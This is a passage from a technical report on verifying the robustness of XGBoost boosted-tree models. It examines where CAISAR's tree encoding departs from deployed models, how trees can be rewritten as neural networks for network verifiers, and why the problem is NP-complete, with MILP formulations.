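3. For each feature, it declares a real number, which is the feature's value, and a proposition that is true if the value is missing.
4. It turns each tree into nested if-then-else terms. The condition at a split is "the feature is missing, or its value is less than the threshold". If the condition holds, the left branch applies, and otherwise the right one does.
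5. It defines a term called "sum", which is a constant plus the values of all the trees.
6. It takes the first row of the dataset and adds a fact about each feature, stating either that the feature is missing or that it is present and equals the value in the row.
7. It prints the result.

Here is how $T_3$ from the three-tree example looks after step 4, in slightly simplified notation. The code numbers trees from 0, so $T_3$ becomes "tree2":

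```
tree2 = if missing_x2 or x2 < 8
        then (if missing_x1 or x1 < 5 then 0.5 else -0.5)
        else 3

sum   = 0 + tree0 + tree1 + tree2
```

CAISAR sends an input exactly equal to a threshold to the right branch, as Kumar's encoding of the earthquake model does. Its conversion records that a two-class model needs a sigmoid, but the logical term omits the sigmoid and stops at the sum, which is enough to determine the class.

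For a dataset that starts with the row (3, 3), step 6 adds these facts:

```
not missing_x1 and x1 = 3
not missing_x2 and x2 = 3
```

The sum is therefore −0.5, which running the model would also show. The 2023 version's output contained only definitions and facts, with no statement to prove. The command accepted time and memory limits but ignored them, and it didn't call a verifier. Users also couldn't state a property because there was no place for a WhyML specification.

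It wouldn't take much to turn this output into a real verification problem. For local robustness at (3, 3) with a distance of 3.5, the two equalities become ranges and the formula gets a goal:

```
not missing_x1 and -0.5 <= x1 <= 6.5
not missing_x2 and -0.5 <= x2 <= 6.5
goal: sum < 0
```

The goal is true, because the highest score in this region is −0.5. Why3 can already pass formulas with real arithmetic to SMT solvers, so three of CAISAR's nine tools could be used on boosted trees this way. The four network verifiers need a graph, so they can't be used this way.

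The parts about missing values are easy to overlook. Without "not missing_x2", a solver can treat $x_2$ as missing whatever its value, and so take the left branch at every split on that feature.

The three routes compare as follows:

| | Neural networks | Support vector machines | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | ONNX or NNet | Text format compatible with scikit-learn | XGBoost's JSON |
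| Internal form | NIR graph | NIR graph | If-then-else terms in Why3 |
| Where the property comes from | WhyML specification | WhyML specification | No property (2023 version) |
| Output | ONNX with VNN-LIB, or SMT-LIB | ONNX with VNN-LIB, or SMT-LIB | Printed Why3 text (2023 version) |

### Where the encoding departs from the deployed model

A proof about the encoded trees applies to the real model only if both give the same output. CEA's *Source file tree.ml* (2025), the conversion code in release 5.0, differs from the 2023 version only in its copyright year, so the simplifications remain.

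XGBoost learns whether to send missing values left or right at each node, but CAISAR always sends them left. The developers flagged this in a code comment that reads "TODO: check if missing can be on the right". CAISAR's parser reads the default directions from the "default_left" field in the JSON file, but the conversion then discards them.

CAISAR's encoding treats a missing value like an extremely low number, sending it left at every split. In a real XGBoost model, a missing value can go left in one tree and right in another, even when no number could take both branches. Suppose $x_1$ is missing and its default direction is left in $T_1$ and right in $T_2$. The trees then return +1 and +1.5, a combination that no numerical value of $x_1$ can produce. With $x_2 = 9$, $T_3$ adds +3 and the score is 5.5, whereas CAISAR's encoding gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. A solver could therefore prove from the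 encoding that the score never exceeds 2.5, but the deployed model would exceed that bound on any such row.

The constant $c$ can go wrong even when no data are missing. For two-class models, CAISAR sets it to 0 and ignores the value in the file. XGBoost stores the starting guess of such a model as a probability $q$, and the corresponding constant is

$$c = \log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is 0 only if $q = 0.5$. That used to be XGBoost's default, so the shortcut would have been right for most models when Bobot wrote the code. Since version 2.0, which came out later in 2023, XGBoost by default estimates the starting value from the training data. The shortcut now fails for most models trained on unbalanced classes, and in fraud detection or lending the classes are nearly always unbalanced.

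Suppose the three-tree model had $q = 0.73$, so that $c$ is about 0.99. The deployed model gives (3, 3) a score of 0.49 and puts it in the positive class. Raising $x_1$ to 4 changes the score to −2.51 and the class to negative, so the model isn't robust even at distance 1. In the encoding, both scores are negative, and a solver would correctly prove the encoded model robust for any distance below 5. Someone might then rely on this proof for the deployed model, which makes it worse than having no proof.

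Number formats cause a smaller discrepancy. XGBoost compares and adds 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas the encoding uses exact real numbers. For an input with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 7.9999999$, the encoding puts $x_2$ below the threshold of 8 and gets a score of −0.5. The nearest 32-bit number to 7.9999999 is 8, so XGBoost sends the input down the right branch and gets +2. This can happen only very close to a threshold, but a solver searches for extreme cases and may well return such an input. Rounding also affects the sum of the leaf values, which could change the class if the score is almost zero. Kumar's conversion to 32-bit precision avoids the threshold problem.

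The conversion also does not support categorical splits. The parser has fields for splits that test membership in a set of categories, but the conversion uses only a node's feature number and threshold. If a model with such splits got through the parser, the conversion would treat them as ordinary comparisons.

CAISAR stops with an error on XGBoost's linear booster, which has no trees, and on DART, a variant that randomly drops trees during training. It also rejects one of the regression objectives as "unimplemented". Its parser lists only regression and two-class classification objectives, so it rejects models with three or more classes as well. These restrictions limit CAISAR's use, but they can't produce a false proof, because the user sees an error. But CAISAR gives no warning when it takes the shortcuts for missing values and for the constant.

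CAISAR checks the conversion by computing each prediction twice, with separate code for the arrays from the JSON file and for the rebuilt trees, and it reports an error if the results differ. This would catch a mistake in rebuilding the trees but not the shortcuts, because the array code, CEA's *Source file predict.ml* (2025), also sends missing values left and sets the constant to 0. Comparing the encoding's predictions with those of XGBoost itself would be a better test and would take only a few lines of code.

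### Support vector machines were once separate too

The changelog of CAISAR (2025) covers every release from 0.1 in July 2022 to 5.0 in December 2025. Release 2.0, in June 2024, merged the separate libraries of definitions that SVMs and networks had used for writing specifications. Release 4.0, in June 2025, allowed an SVM to be translated completely into NIR and so checked with the full range of verifiers. Release 5.0 added radial basis function kernels. None of the entries mentions boosted trees. The introduction to release 5.0, CEA LIST's *CAISAR*, likewise names only neural networks and SVMs as models whose properties the platform can verify. This fits poorly with the claim that CAISAR supports XGBoost models, unless "supports" means only that it can read and translate them. Release 5.0 is also the version on the project's package page, CEA-List's *caisar*, and seems to be the latest.

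NIR also grew over the same period. In release 1.0, from December 2023, CAISAR's *Module Nier_cfg.Node* listed 18 operations, half as many as in release 5.0, and Sign was not among them. The developers added Sign later, and the positivity check in the SVM translation needs an operation like it. So the lack of a suitable operation did not permanently keep SVMs out of the common form.

The most likely explanation for the separate pipeline is that the developers wrote an experimental translation for trees in early 2023, when SVMs also had a separate route, and later focused on SVMs and networks. The paper's use of the word "currently" also supports this explanation. Priorities may have played a part, since CEA-List describes its main application of this research as a French programme on embedded neural networks. This is a guess based on the project's history, and there could also be a technical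 reason. Trees consist of conditions, but NIR has no operation for conditions, and few verifiers accept the ONNX operation that would express them directly. However, an SVM's vote also depends on conditions, and a Sign node was enough to express those. A tree compares one feature with a threshold, which is simpler than an SVM's comparison of two classes, so a Sign node might also work for trees.

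## Could a boosted model be rewritten as a neural network and verified as one?

A boosted model can be rewritten exactly as a neural network using only operations that CAISAR's graph form already has: matrix multiplication, addition, Sign and ReLU. A network verifier may still be unable to prove anything useful about the resulting network.

### An exact encoding

For a feature $x$ and a threshold $t$, the expression

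$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Sign}(t - x))$$

is 1 if $x$ is below $t$ and 0 otherwise, because ReLU turns Sign's −1 into 0. At $x = t$ it is 0, which matches XGBoost's rule that an input equal to the threshold goes right.

A leaf at depth $k$ has $k$ conditions on its path. If a condition requires the feature to be below the threshold, it contributes the comparison's output, and if it requires the opposite, it contributes one minus that output. The sum of these contributions is the number $s$ of satisfied conditions, and

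$$\text{ReLU}(s - (k-1))$$

is 1 if all $k$ conditions hold. If any of them fails, $s$ is at most $k-1$ and the result is 0. Exactly one leaf in each tree gets a 1, so multiplying these results by the leaf values and adding them up gives the tree's output.

In the three-tree example, $T_3$ makes two comparisons. Let $a$ be 1 if $x_2 < 8$ and $b$ be 1 if $x_1 < 5$, with 0 otherwise. Then

$$T_3 = 3(1-a) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(a-b).$$

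Here is the calculation for three inputs, two of which lie exactly on a threshold:

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | Leaf +3 | Leaf +0.5 | Leaf −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| (5, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (3, 8) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The other two trees have only one split each, so they don't need a layer for the leaves. If $c$ is 1 for $x_1 < 4$ and $d$ is 1 for $x_1 < 6$, then $T_1 = -2 + 3c$ and $T_2 = 1.5 - 3.5d$. Placing the three small networks side by side and adding their outputs gives the whole model.

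This construction is old. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) describes a version for regression trees and cites work from as early as 1990 on turning trees into networks. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) proves more generally that two hidden layers of units that output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise can represent every piecewise constant function, and that one hidden layer isn't always enough. Its bounds on network size depend on the number of regions where the function is constant, which can be enormous for a boosted model. Encoding each tree separately avoids this, because the network then grows only with the number of tree nodes.

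Discontinuity alone is therefore no obstacle, except for tools that accept only continuous operations. The objection of Chen and colleagues applies only to those.

The problem has a workaround for some tools that accept only ReLU. The expression $\text{ReLU}(8-x) - \text{ReLU}(7-x)$ is 1 up to $x = 7$, falls in a straight line, and is 0 from $x = 8$. If $x$ is always a whole number, such as a count of missed payments, the encoding is exact for every possible input because none lies on the slope. For other features, the slope can sit between the threshold and the next lower 32-bit number. For a threshold of 8, that gap is about 0.0000005, so the slope is about two million, which can cause numerical errors. A verifier that works with real numbers may also return counterexamples from inside the gap, which no 32-bit input can reproduce.

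### Compilers from trees to tensors

Hummingbird, an open-source compiler, already does this kind of rewriting automatically, though its purpose is fast prediction. Nakandala, Saur and colleagues (2020) present it in *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving*. It turns traditional models, including SVMs and boosted trees, into tensor operations so that they can run on software and hardware built for neural networks. It can translate a tree in three ways.

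The method closest to the encoding above uses three matrix multiplications. The first picks out the feature that each node tests, and the program compares the results with the thresholds. The second computes a score for every leaf by adding 1 for each true comparison that has the leaf on its left and subtracting 1 for each true comparison that has the leaf on its right. The input reaches the leaf whose score equals the number of left turns on its path. In $T_3$, the paths to the leaves with values +0.5, −0.5 and +3 have two, one and zero left turns. At (3, 3) both comparisons are true, so these leaves score 2, 0 and −1, and only the +0.5 leaf matches. The third multiplication looks up the matching leaf's value.

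Hummingbird's other two methods follow a path down the tree. At each step, the program uses the current node's number to look up a feature and a threshold, compares them, and computes the number of the next node. One of them first pads every tree until all its leaves are at the same depth. This makes the next node's number easier to compute, but it needs memory that grows exponentially with depth.

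The matrix method looks the most suitable for verification because its operations are the same for every input. In the path-following methods, the position of the next lookup depends on the input, so a verifier given a whole range of inputs would have to follow several positions at once, which is what a tree verifier does anyway. However, the matrix method evaluates every node. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 nodes, while a prediction normally needs only 8 comparisons.

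That waste matters little for prediction speed. On the largest of six datasets, an XGBoost model with 500 trees took 1,316 seconds on a six-core processor. Compiled with Hummingbird and run on a graphics processor (GPU), it took 4.83 seconds, slightly less than the 5.43 seconds of a GPU program written specifically for trees. A general tensor form can therefore compete with specialised tree code at computing scores. But verification requires bounds on scores, and running the model quickly on many inputs doesn't tighten those bounds.

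### Which verifiers accept the result?

ONNX has an operator for tree ensembles, and a single node can hold an entire boosted model. According to the operator's reference page, *TreeEnsemble*, the node stores the thresholds, the leaf values and the type of each comparison, including tests for set membership. It also stores the branch that a missing value takes at each split, which CAISAR's encoding discards. The operator replaces two older ones, and ONNX's *TreeEnsembleClassifier* marks one of those as deprecated.

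However, these operators belong to "ai.onnx.ml", a separate part of the ONNX standard that covers traditional machine learning. A tool can therefore support many ONNX networks without supporting these operators. Alberti and colleagues count 193 ONNX operators, and CAISAR's graph form covers only a fraction of them.

People who verify neural networks seem to have paid little attention to trees. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 benchmarks and seven tools. None of the benchmarks is a tree ensemble, and no team mentions tree ensembles in describing its tool. One benchmark is based on a model with branches, a database index in which one network's prediction determines which network to use next. The benchmark's designers call this "switch" operation "inconvenient/unsupported" for verification,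 so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole structure. A proof about the new network doesn't apply to the original index.

Verifiers support the sign function better than branching. The competition included traffic-sign recognition networks whose activations take only the values −1 and +1. The α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams list this benchmark among those they entered, though that doesn't mean their tools solved it. PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks, so PyRAT might never prove or refute a property of a converted tree.

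Marabou may be the best match. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists Sign among the operations its complete solver handles, and Marabou can produce a proof certificate that a separate checker confirms. It also accepts "either-or" constraints, which could express a tree without Sign by using one alternative per leaf. Users can add such constraints through Marabou's Python interface when a model doesn't fit into ONNX, as researchers did for Decima, a system that schedules computing jobs with a graph neural network.

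Users can also sometimes add missing support themselves. The *Custom Operators* section of the manual for auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN's core library, explains how to add an operator and a rule for bounding its output. A whole decision tree could be one such operator, with a rule that returns the lowest and highest leaf values the permitted inputs can reach. These bounds are exact for a single tree.

### Why the bounds are loose

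Return to the input (3, 3) with a permitted change of 3.5, so that both features range from −0.5 to 6.5. Since $x_2$ stays below 8, $a$ is always 1 and the encoded score simplifies to

$$F = -1 + 3c + b - 3.5d.$$

Interval arithmetic gives each of $b$, $c$ and $d$ a range from 0 to 1. It therefore puts the maximum at 3, reached when $b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$, instead of −0.5. These values correspond to the same contradictory combination of leaves that made the tree-by-tree sum inaccurate.

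The network form can give even looser bounds because it splits each tree into separate leaf units. With a permitted change of 5, $x_2$ can reach 8 and any leaf of $T_3$ is reachable. The highest possible output of $T_3$ is 3, but interval arithmetic on the encoding gives 3.5 because it allows the leaves with values +3 and +0.5 to be active at the same time. A verifier that treats the whole tree as one operator would avoid this error.

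Modern network verifiers bound each nonlinear operation between two straight lines, which fit ReLU well. If the ReLU's input ranges from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, the gap between the best upper line and the function is at most $\delta/2$, so it shrinks as the range narrows.

Upper and lower lines fit a step badly. Consider the function that is 1 below $t$ and 0 from $t$ onwards. An upper line has to be at least 1 immediately below $t$, and a lower line can't exceed 0 at $t$. The lines are therefore at least 1 apart at the threshold, however narrow the range around it. In the example, the best choice of lines for the three steps reduces the bound from 3 to about 1.92, which still doesn't prove that the score is negative.

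When its bounds are inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the input region and recomputes them on the smaller regions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the linear approximations tighten as the regions shrink, and that a GPU can process tens of thousands of regions at once. For a converted tree, shrinking a region helps only if it removes a threshold from the region, because the jump at a threshold is the same size whether the region containing it is 7 wide or 0.001 wide.

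Splitting does work in the three-tree example. Suppose the verifier repeatedly halves the range of $x_1$ and keeps only the parts it can't yet prove:

| Range of $x_1$ | Thresholds inside | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 6.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 3 | none | −0.5 |
| 3 to 6.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 3 to 4.75 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4.75 to 6.5 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| 4.75 to 5.625 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 5.625 to 6.5 | 6 | −1 |

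Three cuts complete the proof, but a single cut at 6 would have been enough, because the bound is −0.5 below 6 and −1 from 6 onwards. A verifier that splits on the Sign operation makes that cut automatically, provided it also propagates the result back to $x_1$ and derives that $b$ and $c$ are 0 when $x_1$ is at least 6. Marabou's solver splits on individual operations in this way.

So the loose bounds don't rule out a proof, but they shift the work from computing bounds to splitting cases. With hundreds of trees, many thresholds across many features can lie within the permitted region. Halving regions without regard to these thresholds then looks particularly wasteful, since only cuts at thresholds can help and their locations can be read directly from the model.

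### How large does the network get?

Nakandala and colleagues tested models with 500 trees and a maximum depth of 8, which is a realistic size. If every tree were full, the encoding would have these dimensions:

| | One tree | 500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 255 | 127,500 |
| Leaf units | 256 | 128,000 |
| Connections from comparisons to leaves | 2,048 | 1,024,000 |
| Matrix entries, with a separate matrix for each tree | 65,280 | 32.6 million |
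| Matrix entries, with one matrix for all trees | – | 16.3 billion |

Each leaf depends on only eight comparisons, so the number of connections is modest, but tensor software usually also stores a zero for every missing connection. A single matrix for all the trees would take about 65 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the larger of the two GPUs offered at VNN-COMP 2025 had 24 gigabytes of memory. Using a separate matrix for each tree solves the memory problem, but the verifier has to support that arrangement efficiently.

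Something similar happened with a competition benchmark of "two-level lattice" networks, a special design for which fast verification algorithms exist. Kaulen and colleagues report that many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark's designer stacked the separate computation paths into large matrices of mostly zeros. The resulting networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

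Parameter counts are a poor guide to verification difficulty, so the rewritten model may be hard to verify even though its 32.6 million entries are fewer than the 138 million parameters in the competition's largest network. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, yet some of their original verification runs took days. Difficulty depends more on how many operations could have either of two outcomes within the permitted region.

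That number can be much smaller than 127,500. Any comparison whose threshold lies outside the permitted range always gives the same result, and Marabou's preprocessing already removes operations that become linear. Trees that test the same feature against the same threshold can share one comparison. Many real models are also smaller. For example, Kumar's earthquake model has 2,380 leaves in 100 trees and would need at most 2,280 comparisons. Size therefore seems a less fundamental problem than the loose bounds, at least for small permitted changes.

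### Rounding and ties

A mathematically exact encoding can give different outputs from the original model when run on a computer. Nakandala and colleagues compared Hummingbird's outputs with those of the original models in 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm, with a tolerance of about 0.00001. Nine combinations had no mismatches. In the worst case, a random forest, the outputs differed for 0.8% of the records. The largest difference was 0.086, for a LightGBM model. Converting the same models to ONNX's own tree operators produced mismatches in six combinations and a largest difference of 0.115, so the problem isn't specific to matrix multiplication.

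A few mismatches like these are harmless for most uses of prediction, but they could make a property soundly proved for the converted model false for the original.

Mismatched number formats may cause errors even when verifying continuous networks. Alberti and colleagues suspect that precision may explain another false counterexample from Marabou's Python version, because CAISAR writes its specifications with 64-bit numbers and the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones.

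Inputs exactly at a threshold also need care. In ONNX, Sign(0) is 0, but some tools and papers use a sign function that returns only −1 or +1, such as Biau and colleagues' version, which returns +1 at zero. With that version, ReLU(Sign($t - x$)) would be 1 at the threshold and send the input left. In the three-tree example, the input (3, 8) would get a score of −0.5 instead of +2. A verifier could then wrongly certify the model as robust at distance exactly 5, although (3, 8) is a counterexample. Testing the converted model at every threshold would catch this mistake.

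### Smoothing changes the model

Another way to make trees look like ordinary networks is to replace each step with a smooth curve. Biau and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, so that they can continue training the network with gradients. A parameter $\gamma$ controls the curve's steepness. They wanted better predictions, so the retrained network's differences from the original forest are an advantage.

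For verification it is a serious problem, unless the smoothed network is also the one that people deploy. Suppose only the comparison $x_2 < 8$ in $T_3$ is smoothed, with

$$a = \frac{1 - \tanh(\gamma(x_2 - 8))}{2}.$$

With $x_1 = 3$, the smoothed model's score is $2 - 2.5a$. For $\gamma = 1$ and $x_2 = 7.9$, this is about +0.63, whereas the boosted model's score is −0.5, so the smoothed model predicts the wrong class. At $x_2 = 8.1$, the smoothed score is about 0.87 and the boosted model's score is +2. A verifier could prove that the smoothed score stays below 1 for every $x_2$ up to 8.1, but this is false for the boosted model.

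A larger $\gamma$ confines the error to a narrower strip around the threshold but doesn't remove it, because $a$ is always one half at the threshold. A proof about the network could carry over to the original boosted model only with a bound on the difference between the two models, and near a threshold that difference is about half the jump.

### Is a shared route worth having?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that converts a boosted model exactly into a neural network, runs a network verifier on it and compares the result with a tree verifier's. The nearest evidence is CAISAR's SVM experiment, but most of the running time there was probably fixed overhead, so it is weak evidence of how trees would fare. Converting an XGBoost model and giving it to Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN would be a fairly small project, and a negative result would be useful too.

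The best argument for a shared form is that it can cover systems that contain more than a boosted model. Nakandala and colleagues ran 2,317 complete prediction pipelines, averaging 3.3 steps each. Besides the model, a pipeline may rescale features, fill in missing values or turn categories into yes-or-no columns. If the verifier receives only the trees, the user has to describe the effects of the earlier steps by hand, such as the constraint that an applicant has exactly one region. In a graph of the whole pipeline, the region columns come from a single feature, so the constraint holds automatically.

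The same applies when a neural network's output becomes a feature of a boosted model. Someone could compute the network's output range and verify the trees over that range, but this would lose any connection between the outputs, and a proof might fail for that reason alone. A joint encoding keeps the connection. It would also let users compare an old boosted model with a new network, a comparison CAISAR can't currently express.

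Conversion would also let users apply neural network solvers to boosted trees, with access to GPU-based search and Marabou's proof certificates. They could check one tool's verdict against another's, as Alberti and colleagues did for networks. The benefit is less obvious in the simplest and most common case, checking a local robustness property of a single boosted model. There, the conversion replaces comparisons that a computer can reason about exactly with operations that network verifiers have to approximate, and the verifier then spends its time recovering the structure that the conversion obscured.

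A shared specification doesn't require this trade-off, because a platform can keep the trees intact until the verifier is chosen. CAISAR could add a node type for a whole ensemble, modelled on ONNX's operator, and translate it into nested conditions for an SMT solver, Sign operations for a network verifier or a list of boxes for a tree verifier. Each translation would need its own testing, especially for ties and missing values. A graph that mixes trees with network layers would still need a solver that handles both.

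## How do general-purpose solvers verify boosted trees, and how hard is the problem?

MILP and SMT solvers can work directly with a boosted model's comparisons and leaf values, so they don't need the approximations that make a converted model hard for a network verifier. They must still search combinations of leaves, and no known method does this quickly in every case. A single tree is easy to verify, so the difficulty comes from combining trees.

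### Verifying a single tree

Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the nearest counterexample for one tree in a single pass over its nodes. It follows both branches at every node and tracks the largest change to any feature needed to reach that node. Only the branch that the input would not otherwise take requires a change, which moves the tested feature to the threshold. At each leaf with a different class, the algorithm compares the change needed with the smallest found so far.

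Suppose $T_3$ from the three-tree example were a model on its own. At (3, 3) it returns +0.5, the positive class. Raising $x_1$ by 2, to 5, leads to the leaf with value −0.5, which is negative. The remaining leaf, +3, needs a change of 5 and is also positive. The nearest counterexample is therefore at distance 2.

The running time is linear in the number of nodes, and even a full tree of depth 10 has only 2,047. With several trees, one pass over each is not enough, because the same input may not be able to reach the most dangerous leaf in every tree.

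### From 3-SAT to boosted trees

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016) that even deciding whether a model with many trees gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is an input, and checking it takes one run of the model. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

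The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three variables that may be negated, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Kantchelian and colleagues turn any such list into a tree ensemble:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
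2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another.
3. Only one combination of values makes a clause false, so one leaf of its tree stands for "false". With $m$ clauses, that leaf gets the value $-m$, and the tree's other leaves get +1.

If an input satisfies every clause, all the trees return +1 and the score is $m$. If it violates a clause, that clause's tree returns $-m$ and the other trees can add at most $m-1$, so the score is −1 or lower. A positive score is therefore possible exactly when the clauses have a solution.

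For example, the clauses "A or B or C", "not A or not B or C" and "A or not B or not C" are all true when A is true and B and C are false, so the score is 3. When all three variables are false, only the first clause is false, so the score is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1.

Verifying local robustness is just as hard. The input whose features all equal 0.5 represents "everything false", and every combination of true and false lies within distance 0.5 of it. If setting everything to false doesn't satisfy the clauses, this input's score is negative, and the model is locally robust there at distance 0.5 exactly when the clauses have no solution.

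The trees in this construction have only three questions on a path and four leaves each, so limiting the depth of the trees doesn't remove the worst case. But Chen and colleagues show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed. This is because the thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the score is constant within each cell. Two features with 1,000 thresholds each give about a million cells, which a computer can list, whereas a hundred features with one threshold each give $2^{100}$.

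Chen and colleagues also note that finding the nearest counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class for boosted trees and networks, so its worst-case difficulty is not a reason to verify them separately.

### NP-complete does not mean exponential

An NP-complete problem doesn't necessarily need exponential time, though people often read the term that way. It has a polynomial-time solution if P = NP, and whether P = NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ would rule out only polynomial-time methods. A method could still take, say, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which for $n = 100$ is 1,024, compared with about $10^{30}$ for $2^n$.

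Until recently, the main reason to expect exponential time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. The construction above turns $n$ variables into $n$ features, so the hypothesis implied a similar lower bound for verifying boosted trees.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced the refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

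$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. This removes a reason to think that verifying boosted trees must take exponential time, but it doesn't provide a faster verifier. Kantchelian and colleagues translate clauses into trees, but using the new algorithm on trees would require an efficient translation from trees into clauses, and sums of leaf values aren't easy to express as clauses.

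The algorithm is useless in practice anyway. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method practical solvers use. That method derives a new rule from each dead end in the search.

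### Boosted trees as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the nearest counterexample with a MILP solver. Their encoding has one binary variable for each distinct comparison in the model, shared by all the trees that make that comparison and equal to 1 if it is true. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

The three-tree example needs four comparison variables: $p_4$, $p_5$ and $p_6$ for $x_1 < 4$, $x_1 < 5$ and $x_1 < 6$, and $q$ for $x_2 < 8$. The leaf variables are $u_1$ (+1) and $u_2$ (−2) for $T_1$, $v_1$ (−2) and $v_2$ (+1.5) for $T_2$, and $w_1$ (+0.5), $w_2$ (−0.5) and $w_3$ (+3) for $T_3$. For the input (3, 3), the whole problem is to minimise $b$ subject to

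$$
\begin{aligned}
& p_4 \le p_5 \le p_6 \\
& u_1 + u_2 = 1, \quad v_1 + v_2 = 1, \quad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1 \\
& u_1 = p_4, \quad v_1 = p_6, \quad w_1 + w_2 = q \\
& w_1 \le p_5 \le 1 - w_2 \\
& u_1 - 2u_2 - 2v_1 + 1.5v_2 + 0.5w_1 - 0.5w_2 + 3w_3 \ge 0 \\
& 3 - p_4 - p_5 - p_6 \le b, \quad 5(1 - q) \le b.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps the comparisons consistent, so if $x_1$ is below 4, it is also below 5 and 6. The second makes the input reach exactly one leaf per tree.

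The next two lines connect leaves to comparisons. At the root of a tree, the comparison is true exactly when the input reaches a leaf on the left, which gives an equation. The input may never reach a node below the root, so the constraint there has to be an inequality. For example, if $x_2$ is 8 or more, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 0 and $T_3$ does not determine whether $x_1$ is below 5, so the constraint must leave $p_5$ free.

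The fifth line requires a different class. The original score is negative, so the new one has to be at least 0. (MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, but no configuration in this example scores exactly 0.)

The last line measures distance. The value of $x_1$ starts at 3, and each of the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 that it reaches adds 1 to the change, so the change to $x_1$ is $3 - p_4 - p_5 - p_6$. Bringing $x_2$ up to 8 takes a change of 5. Since $b$ must be at least as large as both changes, minimising $b$ gives the largest-change distance. Other distances need only a different objective.

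Known facts about the data are easy to add as constraints. For example, with $K$ region columns, each applicant has exactly one region when exactly $K-1$ of the comparisons "column below 0.5" are true, which a single equation can express.

When a solver finishes, it has proved that no counterexample is nearer than the one it found, up to rounding error. MILP solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small violations of the constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a margin of 0.0001 where an input would otherwise fall exactly on a threshold. This margin is small for most models, but Chen and colleagues report that for a model that detects web spam, the nearest counterexample is only 0.00076 away on average.

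Kantchelian and colleagues tried their encoding on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They used the commercial solver Gurobi to find the nearest counterexamples for 100 images and a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4. Boosted trees and random forests were the least robust of the models they compared, by all four distance measures. The comparison with the neural network and the radial basis function SVM is slightly unfair because the researchers could only run attacks on those two. Attacks may miss the nearest counterexample and so make a model look more robust than it is.

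### Relaxation and branching

A MILP solver first lets the binary variables take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxed problem allows every real solution and many meaningless ones, so its smallest distance is a lower bound on the true one. If a comparison variable comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem in two, fixing that variable at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other. It discards any part that has no solution or whose lower bound is at least the distance to the best counterexample found so far. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables be continuous from the start, because they become 0 or 1 once the comparison variables do.

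In the three-tree example, the smallest relaxed distance is 5/6, far below the correct 5. All four comparison variables equal 5/6, as if each comparison were mostly true. The trees then contribute +0.5, about −1.42 and about +0.92, which add up to 0. If the solver splits on $q$, the relaxed problem has no solution with $q = 1$, where $x_2$ stays below 8, and has a minimum of 5 with $q = 0$. The solver therefore finds the exact answer after one split.

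The relaxation works much better if the distance is fixed in advance and the solver maximises the score. At distance 3.5, $x_2$ can't reach 8, so $q = 1$ from the start. The constraints then force $w_1 = p_5$ and the score becomes

$$-1 + 3p_4 + p_5 - 3.5p_6.$$

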